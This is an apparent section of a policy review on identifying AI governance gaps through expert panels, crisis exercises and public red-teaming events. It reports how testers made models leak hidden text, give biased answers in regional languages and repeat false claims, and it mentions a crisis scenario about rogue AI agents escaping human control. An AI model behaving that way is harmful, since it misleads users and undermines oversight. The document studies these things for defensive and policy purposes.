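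The experts only mildly agreed that the EU should mainly update existing laws for sectors such as health and transport instead of passing new ones on AI. Their average answer was 3.58 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and they still saw a law on AI liability as an important addition. They were much clearer about self-regulation, since 80 per cent disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on it.

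### The most desirable policies seemed unlikely

The panel rated several possible developments for both desirability and probability, again from 1 to 5. These are the averages for the six that the experts on balance wanted:

| Possible development | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong instruments of global AI governance by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| New ways for EU citizens to take part, such as citizen panels | 4.14 | 2.82 |
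| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems at the core of the EU's approach | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| A powerful AI Office with enough resources within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach remains suitable as AI improves | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| Severe restrictions on ever larger models for safety reasons | 3.33 | 2.68 |

Ojanen and colleagues call this a desirability-probability gap. It is widest for global governance and citizen participation, the two developments the experts wanted most. But severe restrictions on large models were both the least probable and the least desired of the six developments, so the experts did not always rate a development as less likely the more they wanted it.

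SHERPA's experts gave 52 possible measures an average of 3.99 for desirability and 3.21 for probability. This gap of 0.78 is not much smaller than the average of 0.93 in the European table, so reformers may feel much of this pessimism about any list of reforms. The gaps for global governance and citizen participation are more informative because they are well above the average. Ojanen and colleagues suspect that talk of an AI race is one reason, because it makes policies that might slow Europe down seem unrealistic.

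On the pacing problem, 81 per cent of the experts in the first round thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years and that regulatory gaps would result. This is evidence that specialists expect gaps, but it does not identify specific gaps.

### What 272 experts thought of 24 risks

The largest of the four panels had 272 experts from 37 countries. It held three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and policymakers from national governments.

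The 24 risks came from the AI Risk Repository, whose creators had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. Each expert assessed only the risks within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. For every risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it could cause in the next five years. Unlike the European panel, they could revise their answers in later rounds.

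They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue existing practices and add no measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table below gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest expected severity, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

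| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks remained above 10 per cent: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 remained at 5 per cent or more. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and probably require action.

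These figures depend heavily on the definition of "catastrophic", which covers more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to democracy or privacy. A figure of 21 per cent is therefore the estimated chance of any of these harms, not of a million deaths alone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different harms in mind. They also warn against combining the 24 probabilities, because many of the catastrophes would probably be connected.

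The effect of mitigations is also hard to interpret, because the researchers deliberately kept the description short. One expert may have imagined compulsory safety tests and another a public information campaign, so the results do not show which missing rule would reduce a risk. The fall for competitive dynamics, from 16.6 to 7 per cent, may also be too optimistic. Competition is one of the main reasons companies and governments hesitate to take precautions, but the scenario assumes that they take them anyway.

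The ranking also depends on how the researchers divided up the subject. "Dangerous capabilities" overlaps with "cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm", and the second category includes both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal with an ordinary chatbot, which call for quite different laws. A supplied list can also hide an issue that it includes. Harm to AI systems themselves was on the list, but the survey's scale measured harm to people, institutions and the environment. Saeri and colleagues left the item out of their main charts and warn against reading its low scores as a judgment that it is unimportant.

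Each expert, whatever their field, also chose the three risks that concerned them most. The votes were widely spread, with only 26.8 per cent of experts choosing the most popular option, weapons and cyberattacks. Excessive reliance on AI came eighth in this vote but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been reacting to prominent risks outside their own fields, or may have cared about something the severity scale did not measure.

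### Those who suffer and those who are responsible

The study's experts rated seven groups, from developers to the public, on how vulnerable each was to each risk and how responsible it was for dealing with it, using scales from 1 to 5. AI users and other people affected by AI decisions received median vulnerability scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. The affected people mostly received 2 or 3 for responsibility, while developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) received 4 or 5 across most risks.

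This mismatch is not itself a governance gap. Saeri and colleagues compare it to air travel, where passengers suffer most in a crash but nobody expects them to inspect the engines. They explain that other dangerous industries connect the people at risk with those responsible for safety through compulsory standards, enforcement and liability. They argue that AI has a governance gap because such arrangements are new or missing, which leaves the public with little recourse and developers under little pressure. This argument is the researchers' own and draws on wider literature, since the survey did not ask the experts which laws exist.

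The responsibility scale makes the gap harder to locate because the researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, then asked for a single score. A regulator that ought to prevent a harm but has no power to do so is a clear example of a governance gap. Experts might give it a high score for its obligation, a low one for its capability, or something in between. Separate scores would have shown where obligation exceeds capability, and a future Delphi could collect them without much extra work.

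The experts agreed most about extreme scores. The researchers counted a score as consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers lay within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent were exactly on it. Of the combinations of group and risk with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81 per cent met this standard, compared with 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could settle many disagreements about vulnerability, because vulnerability is largely a question of fact. Disagreements about responsibility are more often about questions of value, such as how far a supplier should answer for what its customers do.

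### Was SHERPA a failure?

SHERPA's organisers wanted experts to agree on the most pressing ethical problems of AI and the best ways to address them. In the final round, 43 experts could each choose up to three measures from a shortlist of fifteen. Only 16 of them (37 per cent) chose the most popular measure, methods for testing AI systems thoroughly. Guidelines and toolkits for developers received 13 votes, and dialogue with stakeholders received 10. No legislative measure had reached the shortlist.

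This meant the project failed in its own aim. Stahl and colleagues suggest two reasons. "AI" covers so many technologies that the experts may have had different ones in mind, and the problems and remedies depend on each other so much that ranking them separately makes little sense. For example, a law on AI might rely on a technical standard, which might in turn rely on a method for detecting bias.

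The study's design also affected which measures made the shortlist. The organisers averaged each measure's scores for desirability, feasibility and probability, which favours things that are easy to do, such as education campaigns, over laws that might achieve more but are hard to pass. Many measures' scores also differed by less than 0.15 points, about the margin of error, so chance partly decided which measures ranked in the top fifteen.

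The study also gave the experts little chance to reach consensus. They named issues in the first round, rated them in the second, and chose measures in the third, so they never answered the same question twice. At least 17 of the people who chose measures in the third round had not given usable answers in the second. The researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had changed their mind, because the replies were anonymous even to them.

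The lack of agreement can still be informative. Experts who favoured the same measure often disagreed about who should carry it out. For the testing methods, their suggestions included "global experts", "Europe", "industries" and an "AI coalition". This kind of gap, where a task has no agreed owner, would not have appeared in a ranking of only the winning measures. At the OECD group's meeting in November 2024, an expert recommended publishing the distribution of opinions instead of relying on consensus. If SHERPA had set out to do that, as a policy Delphi does, its results would have looked more successful, but they would still have given little help to a minister deciding what to do first.

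SHERPA's low scores for legislation are weak evidence against regulation today. The experts gave them in 2020, before the EU proposed its AI Act, and the averaging probably put laws at a disadvantage. Ojanen's panel, which answered four years later and considered specific European policies, preferred enforceable rules to self-regulation.

### How the gaps differ from those in crisis exercises

Panels and crisis exercises both find that governments depend heavily on a few AI companies, but they emphasize different consequences. Players in an exercise notice that they need a company's knowledge or its help to switch something off, and ask for ways to share information. Panellists worry more about the companies' power over markets, politics and their own regulators. Ojanen's experts therefore supported stricter competition rules and public investment in computing infrastructure, neither of which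 would help a Cabinet during an attack. Concentration of power also appears in SHERPA's open answers, the OECD's priorities and the Delphi on 24 risks, making it the most consistent concern of the four panels. However, the last two Delphis supplied lists that already included it, so the agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be.

Both methods also revealed a shortage of expertise. The ministers in the FlowGPT exercises needed people who could assess a model within hours, while Ojanen's panel was concerned with the staff who apply the law every day. The same specialists could probably do both jobs, so the two findings together make a stronger case for hiring them than either does alone, especially since they came from different organisers and methods.

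Experts can add detail about thresholds that a short exercise does not provide. European and Canadian players asked for agreed points at which governments must act. An OECD survey of 166 experts, with a public consultation that drew 45 participants, examined what such thresholds should look like. Respondents wanted several types for different purposes, thought outsiders should be able to verify them, and did not want companies or governments to set them alone. They disagreed about what should happen when an AI system crosses one. Experts who discussed the results in November 2024 distinguished how much risk is tolerable, which depends on values, from how much risk a system poses. Creating a threshold for government action therefore involves at least three tasks: choosing a limit, measuring whether a system has reached it, and agreeing on the response.

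Rating scales can miss practical gaps in international cooperation. In the European Delphi, experts rated the importance of cooperation through the United Nations at 2.79 out of 5 on average, and cooperation on technical standards at 3.63. These scores indicate which forum the experts trust more, but not whether anyone can reach the right official in Beijing. RAND's players noticed that this channel was missing because they needed it, whereas people filling in a questionnaire about global governance have no particular reason to think of it.

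The panels named weak liability rules, growing inequality and the lack of a role for citizens, the kind of slow problems that exercises tend to miss.

The choice of participants accounts for some of these differences. RAND invited officials and analysts to play a national security committee, while Ojanen and colleagues recruited mainly academics, think tanks and EU policymakers who specialise in regulation. Security officials would probably also mention attacks more often in a questionnaire, and regulatory specialists might ask about liability even during a simulated cyberattack. To separate the effect of the method from that of the participants, an organiser would have to give similar groups the same problem, once as an exercise and once as a panel.

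## What can public testing of AI models show about the rules?

Unlike most crisis exercises and expert panels, public model red-teaming has participants work directly with AI models. Members of the public, specialists or officials all follow the same instructions to try to make real AI systems misbehave, and the organisers use the results to inform policy. Like all model red-teaming, it tests a product rather than a law or a plan, so learning anything about the rules takes a further step.

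In 2023, an early event at the hacker conference DEF CON drew 2,244 people, who tested eight language models over two and a half days and produced more than 17,000 conversations, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three later pilots, each with a government partner.

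| Pilot | Testers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA, United States, September–October 2024, online | 457 enrolled residents | Three language models, acting as a TV guide, a meal planner and a travel adviser |
| CAMLIS conference, United States, October 2024, in person | A team chosen from the 30 best scorers in ARIA | Models and office software from four owners |
| Singapore, November–December 2024, in person and online | 54 specialists, then 308 online participants | Four language models, for cultural bias |

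Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, helped run all three pilots and the DEF CON event. Several of the paper's authors work there, and another works for the Singaporean agency involved, so most of the evidence comes from people describing their own events.

### The American pilots

Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) is a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and the organisers invited ethicists, lawyers and regulators as well as programmers. Testers tried to make three AI applications misbehave by getting a TV guide to reveal plot twists, a meal planner to ignore dietary needs, and a travel adviser to give false information.

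NIST (2025) told testers that these harmless tasks stood in for more serious risks. Plot twists, for example, represented private or dangerous information. Using stand-ins lets the public take part without looking for dangerous material, but it also weakens the evidence, because a developer may have carefully trained a model to protect dangerous information without training it to withhold the endings of television series.

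An application also failed if it withheld information it was allowed to give, so it could not pass by refusing everything. Afterwards, testers reported how many attempts they had made, how many had succeeded and how much effort this took. Expert annotators read 508 conversations from all parts of the pilot. In the main set of ratings, they found a violation 185 times, found none 445 times and could not tell 111 times. Even with simple tasks, it was often unclear whether a model had broken its rules.

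The full pilot was broader than the public exercise. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that NIST tested seven applications from five organisations, using fixed lists of prompts, red-teaming and ordinary use. NIST published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. The travel adviser's worst score came from red-teaming (2.88), the TV guide's from ordinary use (4.29) and the meal planner's from the fixed prompts (6.30), so red-teaming alone would have missed the worst score for two of the three. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.

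The exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, is the most relevant to policy because its testers evaluated a government document as well as the models. They looked for faults in the models across six categories of risk and judged whether NIST's risk framework for generative AI was useful for this work.

Testers found 139 new ways around the AI systems' safeguards and found some of the framework's categories too vague to use, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The vagueness is a problem with the guidance, regardless of how any particular model behaves. If a category is vague, two competent testers can disagree about whether a model has failed, and a company can choose the interpretation that suits it.

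Outsiders can't check either finding because the organisers' report was never published. A participant confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025). The Decoder, citing WIRED, reports that people familiar with the matter said the report went unpublished to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

### Singapore's multilingual exercise

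Singapore published much more. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the whole process. IMDA, which both promotes and regulates the digital economy, wanted to know how models handle Asian languages and cultures, since most bias testing concentrates on Western ones.

Partner institutes in nine countries helped find 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. In online workshops before the tests, these specialists chose the kinds of bias that most concerned them in their own countries. They started from categories in a common bias test designed for English speakers in the United States. The Indian group added caste, and the Vietnamese group was concerned about bias against young people because respect for age is strong in Vietnam.

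The testers had to behave like ordinary users instead of attackers, and did not know which model they were using. A biased answer earned three points if it took one prompt, two points if it took two and one point if it took three. IMDA rewarded short conversations because it wanted to build an automatic test from them later. Testers could also earn bonus points for variety and for covering several kinds of bias. Annotators then decided whether each flagged answer was harmful.

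At the event in Singapore, testers flagged 2,209 answers and annotators accepted 1,335 of them. In the online round, testers flagged 3,104 answers and annotators accepted 1,887. At the Singapore event, annotators accepted 49 per cent of the flagged answers in English and 67 per cent of those in regional languages. IMDA treats this difference as a sign, though not proof, that safeguards work less well outside English.

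Two things weaken the comparison. The percentages are shares of the answers that testers flagged, so they don't show how often the models gave biased answers. Also, IMDA staff marked the English answers, while an annotator from each country marked those in its own language. The figures would differ in the same way if the IMDA staff were stricter.

IMDA found annotation the hardest part of the project. In one borderline case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A tester flagged this as too narrow, but IMDA points out that many people in India look for a partner from their own region.

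The challenge led to more testing. IMDA began turning the data into benchmarks, and reported that IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, was looking to run a similar challenge. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom also led a joint exercise on evaluating models in different languages, for an international network of AI safety institutes. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes the challenge as supporting the network's work.

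A second challenge followed in 2026, with more than 80 participants from fourteen countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) explains that they tested whether simulated applications would leak protected data. To succeed, a tester had to obtain a hidden piece of text, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful. The applications tended to leak faster in languages they had not been tuned for. One participant needed more than an hour to obtain the text in English, then succeeded immediately in Khmer with the same application, though they may have learned from the first attempt. According to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, the full report also found the weakness more pronounced in regional languages and proposed ways to address it.

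Officials from the AI governance working group of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) observed the second challenge. They could use the results in regional guidance, but neither challenge requires developers to change anything.

### Chatbots in the classroom

Public testing can also take place in a single conference session. At TrustCon 2025, Columbia University's Technology & Democracy Initiative and Humane Intelligence brought together regulators, academics, campaigners and people who work on safety at technology companies. *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) describes how participants tested chatbots in two roles, a history tutor called "Ask the Historian" and a virtual therapist. They also practised turning the results into recommendations for product teams, lawyers and company leaders.

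One participant falsely told the history tutor that Sigmund Freud was afraid of spiders, and the model repeated the claim later in the conversation. A teacher might correct the mistake in a pupil's homework, but Weedon and colleagues worry about pupils who keep relying on such a tool. In other conversations, models that had kept to appropriate limits in English gave unsuitable personal advice in Spanish.

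Weedon and colleagues don't report how many people took part or how often the models failed, so the workshop is best used to find questions for larger tests. Its most useful point for policy is that some of the harms were not ones companies usually count as business risks. A company has little reason to address such harms unless a rule or a customer requires it.

### From a model's fault to a governance gap

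A fault in a model reveals a governance gap only if no rule, standard or responsible body would have caught it. Existing law sometimes catches such faults. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes the case of Jake Moffatt, whom Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt got a remedy without a new law on AI.

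The language problem in Singapore is a better candidate for a gap in the rules. Suppose a South Korean employer wants to use a foreign model to answer job applicants, and the model shows more bias in Korean than in English. The organisers would first have to confirm the fault by asking the same questions in both languages and having the same bilingual people mark the answers, which the 2024 challenge did not do.

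They would then ask whether the employer could have discovered the problem before buying. According to IMDA, popular bias tests hardly cover regional biases, and most tests in other languages measure how well a model performs, not whether it is biased. Developers also have no common standard for stating how well a model works in each language. Llama came with a statement that it did not support Korean, and Claude with no claims about any language, yet all the models could reply in the regional languages. An employer could easily mistake a fluent answer in Korean for a sign that somebody had tested the model in that language.

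The next step is to check existing law. A ban on discrimination in hiring might apply to the employer whatever software it used. If so, applicants would have a remedy, and the gap would be the employer's lack of information about the model. If no such law applied, a rule would be missing as well. IMDA did not examine the laws of the nine countries, so its exercise is evidence only of the gap in standards and information.

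Finally, somebody has to notice if several employers report the same fault in different models. No institution has that job in the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, and testing alone could not have revealed this gap.

### Is red-teaming a form of governance?

On 12 September 2023, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, held an online workshop to inform the UK government before its AI Safety Summit that November. Participants came from universities, charities, companies, the legal profession and government. According to Hicks and colleagues, the workshop concluded that red-teaming is one tool for managing risk and "not a governance mechanism in itself". It also concluded that governments, if they make anything compulsory, should require a broad approach to managing risk rather than one particular method.

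A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required red-teaming of some models, and the EU's AI Act makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models disclose their adversarial testing. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Hoda Heidari argues that it was still unclear what a red-teaming exercise had to include. If the requirement is vague, a company can meet it with an easy test. Weedon and colleagues, who favour red-teaming, also ask whether organisations do it to reduce risk or "just to check a box".

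In partial reply, Kennedy and colleagues argue that public exercises help public bodies meet their own responsibilities for AI and give smaller companies access to testing they could not otherwise afford. On this view, the exercise is not governance, and its value depends on whether somebody with authority uses the results.

The 2023 workshop also concluded that red-teaming suits known and medium-term risks but is of limited use for unknown risks and for chronic ones, which build up slowly. Others disagree about unknown risks. Mark Przybocki of NIST says in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal effects nobody knew of beforehand. What testers find depends heavily on their instructions. Singh and colleagues found that organisers prefer open-ended instructions when they want to discover new harms and specific ones when they want to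 assess familiar harms. But nobody has answered the objection about chronic risks. A session of a few hours cannot show how a year with an unreliable AI history tutor affects a pupil.

### Who benefits, and who fixes the faults?

Singh and colleagues, from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, conducted 26 interviews and observed three public events. They object that the public usually gets to test only systems that companies have already built, and has no say in whether or how to build them. The companies receive data they can use to improve their products, and one student at the DEF CON event suspected that the companies were "just harvesting data".

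Finding a fault also doesn't mean that anyone will repair it. Companies rarely told the outside testers they hired what had been done about the findings. Repair is difficult even for a willing company, because it can't simply patch a model as it would ordinary software. One developer said in an interview that the people who know how to reduce a harm work on the underlying model, but the customers who deploy it are often the ones with the power to do so.

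The main reply comes from Singh and colleagues, who say that the events educate people. Participants see for themselves that a model can give a confident answer that is wrong, and this has some value even if the company ignores every result. However, it does not help a regulator find a missing rule.

The CAMLIS exercise had a government partner, but its report was not published. This is a strong counterexample to Kennedy and colleagues' further claim that a government partner makes an exercise serve the public interest. It would be safer to settle before testing starts who will publish the findings, by when, and which company or authority must respond.

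Singh and colleagues cite cybersecurity as a model, where researchers tell a system's owner about a serious flaw and allow time to fix it before making it public. They also warn that compulsory publication could lead companies to run fewer or easier tests. An organiser can reduce that risk by having someone other than the company choose the tasks, as IMDA did when it asked specialists in each country which biases to look for.

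## How reliable are the findings?

Horizon-scanning panels have some record of picking issues that later became important, though few people have measured that record properly. Most AI crisis exercises are too recent to have a record, so for now their design is the main evidence about their reliability.

### What became of the first fifteen issues

The yearly conservation scan has the longest record. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the fifteen issues that the first panel chose in 2009. Five issues, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to collect environmental data, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged.

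The hit rate, meaning the share of flagged issues that later proved important, depends on where one draws the line:

- Strict standard (widespread effects only): 5 of 15, or 33 per cent.
- Loose standard (widespread or moderate effects): 11 of 15, or 73 per cent.

Both figures are uncertain because the list is so short. Treating the fifteen issues as a random sample of what such panels choose gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 15 to 58 per cent for the strict rate and about 48 to 89 per cent for the loose one. Sutherland and Ockendon wrote that "almost all" the issues had grown in importance, which is generous, since at most twelve of the fifteen had. A change in denitrifying bacteria, for example, had not.

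According to Wintle and colleagues, the reviewers reached these judgments by writing a short review of each topic, counting the scientific and news articles that mentioned it before and after 2009, and scoring its change in importance in a Delphi-style procedure. Sutherland led both the scan and the review, so the scores are partly an organiser's assessment of his own work. The article counts are harder to bias, but they measure attention instead of harm, and publishing the list may have drawn attention to the issues.

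The strongest point in the panel's favour is that its three successes were not common knowledge at the time, since a panel deserves little credit for naming something that everyone already expects. When the organisers questioned twelve global conservation organisations in 2010, 77 per cent of respondents had not heard of microplastics as an issue, 54 per cent had not heard of synthetic meat, and 31 per cent had not heard of mobile sensing.

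### What the hit rate leaves out

A hit rate does not count important developments that the panel missed. The conservation scans began because of such a miss. According to Sutherland and Ockendon, President George W. Bush announced a programme in 2006 to introduce biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental costs, which became clear only much later. To count misses systematically, a reviewer could list the developments that mattered most to conservation over ten years, without looking at the scans, and then check how many the panels had named. Wintle and colleagues say that research on missed issues is still needed.

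The review also had no comparison group. Many issues that worry experts may grow in importance whether or not a panel selects them. The issues a panel rejects could provide the comparison. Participants in the 2026 scan scored 88 issues and published fifteen. In 2036, reviewers could judge all 88 without knowing which had been published. If the rejected issues had grown in importance just as often as the published ones, the months of scoring, checking and discussion would not have improved on the participants' first suggestions.

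Successful warnings can look like false alarms. In 2016, the panel warned that melting sea ice could open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents this for at least sixteen years. A reviewer who looked only for unregulated fishing would count the warning as a mistake. But the panel cannot take credit for the agreement either. Sutherland and colleagues concede that nobody can determine whether naming an issue in a scan changed what happened to it.

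An issue's wording also affects how reviewers score it. In the 2026 scan, Sutherland and colleagues look back at only six of the issues from 2016. One is artificial superintelligence, which they say has developed rapidly, citing conservationists' use of AI to identify species, analyse sound recordings and make maps. This shows that the panel was right to expect AI to matter for conservation, but none of these tasks requires superintelligence. A reviewer who judged the issue as worded would give it a lower score than one who judged the general subject. Panels on AI governance will have the same problem with items such as "concentration of power", unless they write down in advance what would count as the issue having arrived.

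### Evaluations that counted the misses

Health services also scan for new developments, because an expensive new device or test can spread through hospitals before anyone has checked whether it is worth the money. In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004) evaluated the UK's National Horizon Scanning Centre the way doctors evaluate a diagnostic test, comparing its predictions of which technologies would have an impact with experts' opinions of the actual impact three to five years later.

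Simpson and colleagues report four percentages. The table gives counts that match all four after rounding, but the true counts may differ slightly.

| | Had an impact | Had no impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre predicted an impact | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Centre predicted no impact | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 7 | 111 | 118 |

The four percentages answer different questions:

- Sensitivity, 71 per cent. Of the technologies that had an impact, how many had the centre predicted? (5 of 7)
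- Specificity, 73 per cent. Of those that had no impact, how many had it correctly dismissed? (81 of 111)
- Positive predictive value, 14 per cent. Of those it expected to have an impact, how many did? (5 of 35)
- Negative predictive value, 98 per cent. Of those it dismissed, how many indeed had no impact? (81 of 83)

A scan can have a high hit rate, or positive predictive value, simply because the panel lists only a few safe choices. The centre's hit rate was 14 per cent, lower than the conservation scan's 33 or 73 per cent, but it missed only two of the seven technologies that mattered. Nobody knows how many issues the conservation panel missed.

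The counts also allow a comparison with chance, which the conservation review lacks. Picking 35 of the 118 technologies at random would have found about two of the seven, so the centre's five is a real improvement. The 98 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because dismissing every technology would have been right 94 per cent of the time. These results rest on a handful of cases, so the confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from 36 to 92 per cent.

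Simpson and colleagues call the accuracy acceptable, with two reservations. Early warning systems exist largely to help control how technologies spread, so a good warning may reduce the impact it predicted. The experts who judged the actual impact may also have been wrong.

Whether a 14 per cent hit rate is good enough depends on what officials do with each warning. The centre flagged seven technologies for every one that had an impact, so investigating all of them is worthwhile only if the benefit of identifying one that will have an impact is more than seven times the cost of investigating each. A two-page briefing on each technology could easily meet this condition, but a new agency for each could not.

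More recent evaluations measured less. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) examined a Spanish programme that identified 338 new health technologies between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of the programme's main sources, 31 per cent of the technologies went on to receive a full assessment, always three years after the scan found them. This figure probably understates the programme's success, because technologies found near the end of the period had not yet had three years to be assessed. However, a full assessment shows only that an agency took an interest in a technology, possibly because of the scan, not that the technology changed health care. The figure also leaves out any fully assessed technologies that the scan missed.

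Ng, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons*, compared the work of Singapore's health scanning agency with a list of ten trends from its Canadian counterpart. Of the twenty technologies the Singaporean agency had assessed in depth, fourteen matched a trend on the Canadian list, but they covered only five of the ten trends. The comparison measures agreement between the two agencies, which may share the same blind spots.

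*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites a review that found a long-term Delphi on health had made accurate predictions for 14 of 18 issues (78 per cent). This is close to the conservation scan's loose hit rate, but the two figures are comparable only if "accurate" and "moderate effects" mean much the same thing. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* notes that the field has no standard guidance on reporting how a team identified, selected and ranked its items. Without such guidance, an outsider can't easily tell whether one panel did better than another or just had items that were easier to predict.

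Panels on AI governance are harder to evaluate than panels on health technology because it is much harder to say what they missed. A health agency can list the devices that manufacturers are developing and check later which ones hospitals adopted, but nobody has a complete list of possible governance gaps.

### How the choice of scenario steers the results

Organisers influence an exercise's findings through their choice of scenarios. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency derived a list of the capabilities the country needed from fifteen National Planning Scenarios. Twelve of them concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards terrorist threats, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. Suppose planners rank each capability by how many scenarios call for it. Even if experts judge every scenario perfectly, a capability that is useful only against terrorists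 can score up to twelve, while one that is useful only in other emergencies can score three at most, however common those emergencies are.

As a remedy, the paper proposes varying scenarios along axes fixed in advance, which makes such choices visible but does not remove them. Its own scenarios cover four severe threats from AI, mostly with a clear triggering event. Where several scenarios fitted the same combination, the researchers chose a more severe one. They acknowledge that most of their scenarios suit a future of fast AI progress better than one of slow progress. A government that relied on these scenarios would therefore learn less about problems that develop slowly, a weakness RAND's exercises share.

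Other possibilities never reach the experts. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those that assessors expect to occur less than once in 100,000 years.

Planners can also choose the right subject and get the details wrong. An influenza pandemic was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which was a defining feature of Covid-19. The warning counts as a success by a simple hit rate, because a pandemic came. But a plan that concentrates on isolating visibly ill people will fail if many of those spreading the disease feel well. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios.

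An AI exercise can fail by leaving ministers confident in a plan that works for only one kind of model. The organisers of the FlowGPT exercises guarded against this by introducing an open-weight model in the second turn.

RAND's team wrote Robot Insurgency to study both large cyberattacks that use AI and the loss of human control over AI. Smith and colleagues say they decided to "lean into" loss of control because people often describe the possible harm as very large. RAND's funders included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who also support other work on catastrophic risks from AI, although RAND states that donors do not influence its findings.

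This choice affected the results. Smith and colleagues list seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks. Four of the nineteen items make sense only if an AI agent is acting on its own: an analysis of its intentions, a way to strike back at it, a channel for discussing it with Beijing, and rules of engagement for fighting it. The other fifteen, such as attribution and backups for critical infrastructure, would also be useful after a cyberattack by people, so most of the list does not depend on the most speculative part of the scenario. But the rogue agents took up the whole second turn, so players had less time to notice other gaps.

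### Who takes part, and who writes up the results

Recruitment has a similar influence on the findings. RAND found its officials largely through their work on AI policy, their interest in the subject or recommendations from its own AI experts. Officials who thought the danger from AI was exaggerated were unlikely to be invited this way, and they might have asked for something quite different.

Ojanen and colleagues say the composition of their European policy Delphi panel may partly explain why the danger of regulation stifling innovation came last, with an average rank of 5.10. If half the panel had come from industry and all of them had ranked this danger first, while the rest still averaged 5.10, its overall average would have been about 3.05. That is better than the 3.38 that put AI infrastructure in first place. Industry experts would not all agree, but the calculation shows how easily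 a different panel could have changed the order.

The panel's main finding, that enforcement needs sufficient resources, is more robust. There is some reason to doubt it, because the researchers recruited some policymakers from the Commission department that contains the AI Office, which would receive part of the money. But fifteen of the eighteen people who answered this question considered such resources somewhat or very important. Even if all five policymakers in that round were among the fifteen, ten of the other thirteen people agreed. Most of the support therefore came from outside the EU institutions, though a panel of mostly regulation specialists may value enforcement more than other people do.

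Panels in other fields have similar imbalances. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* acknowledges that most of its respondents came from developed economies and that industry, communities and policymakers were under-represented.

The organisers usually interpret the results as well. At RAND, the analysts who sorted the notes had also watched the exercises, and two RAND colleagues reviewed the report. Ojanen and colleagues wrote the survey questions and then picked out the main themes from the answers. In the pilot of *Capability-Based Planning*, the research team itself rated how useful each government capability would be. Organisers can skew the results without being dishonest, because people who have spent months on a scenario about rogue AI will naturally notice remarks about it.

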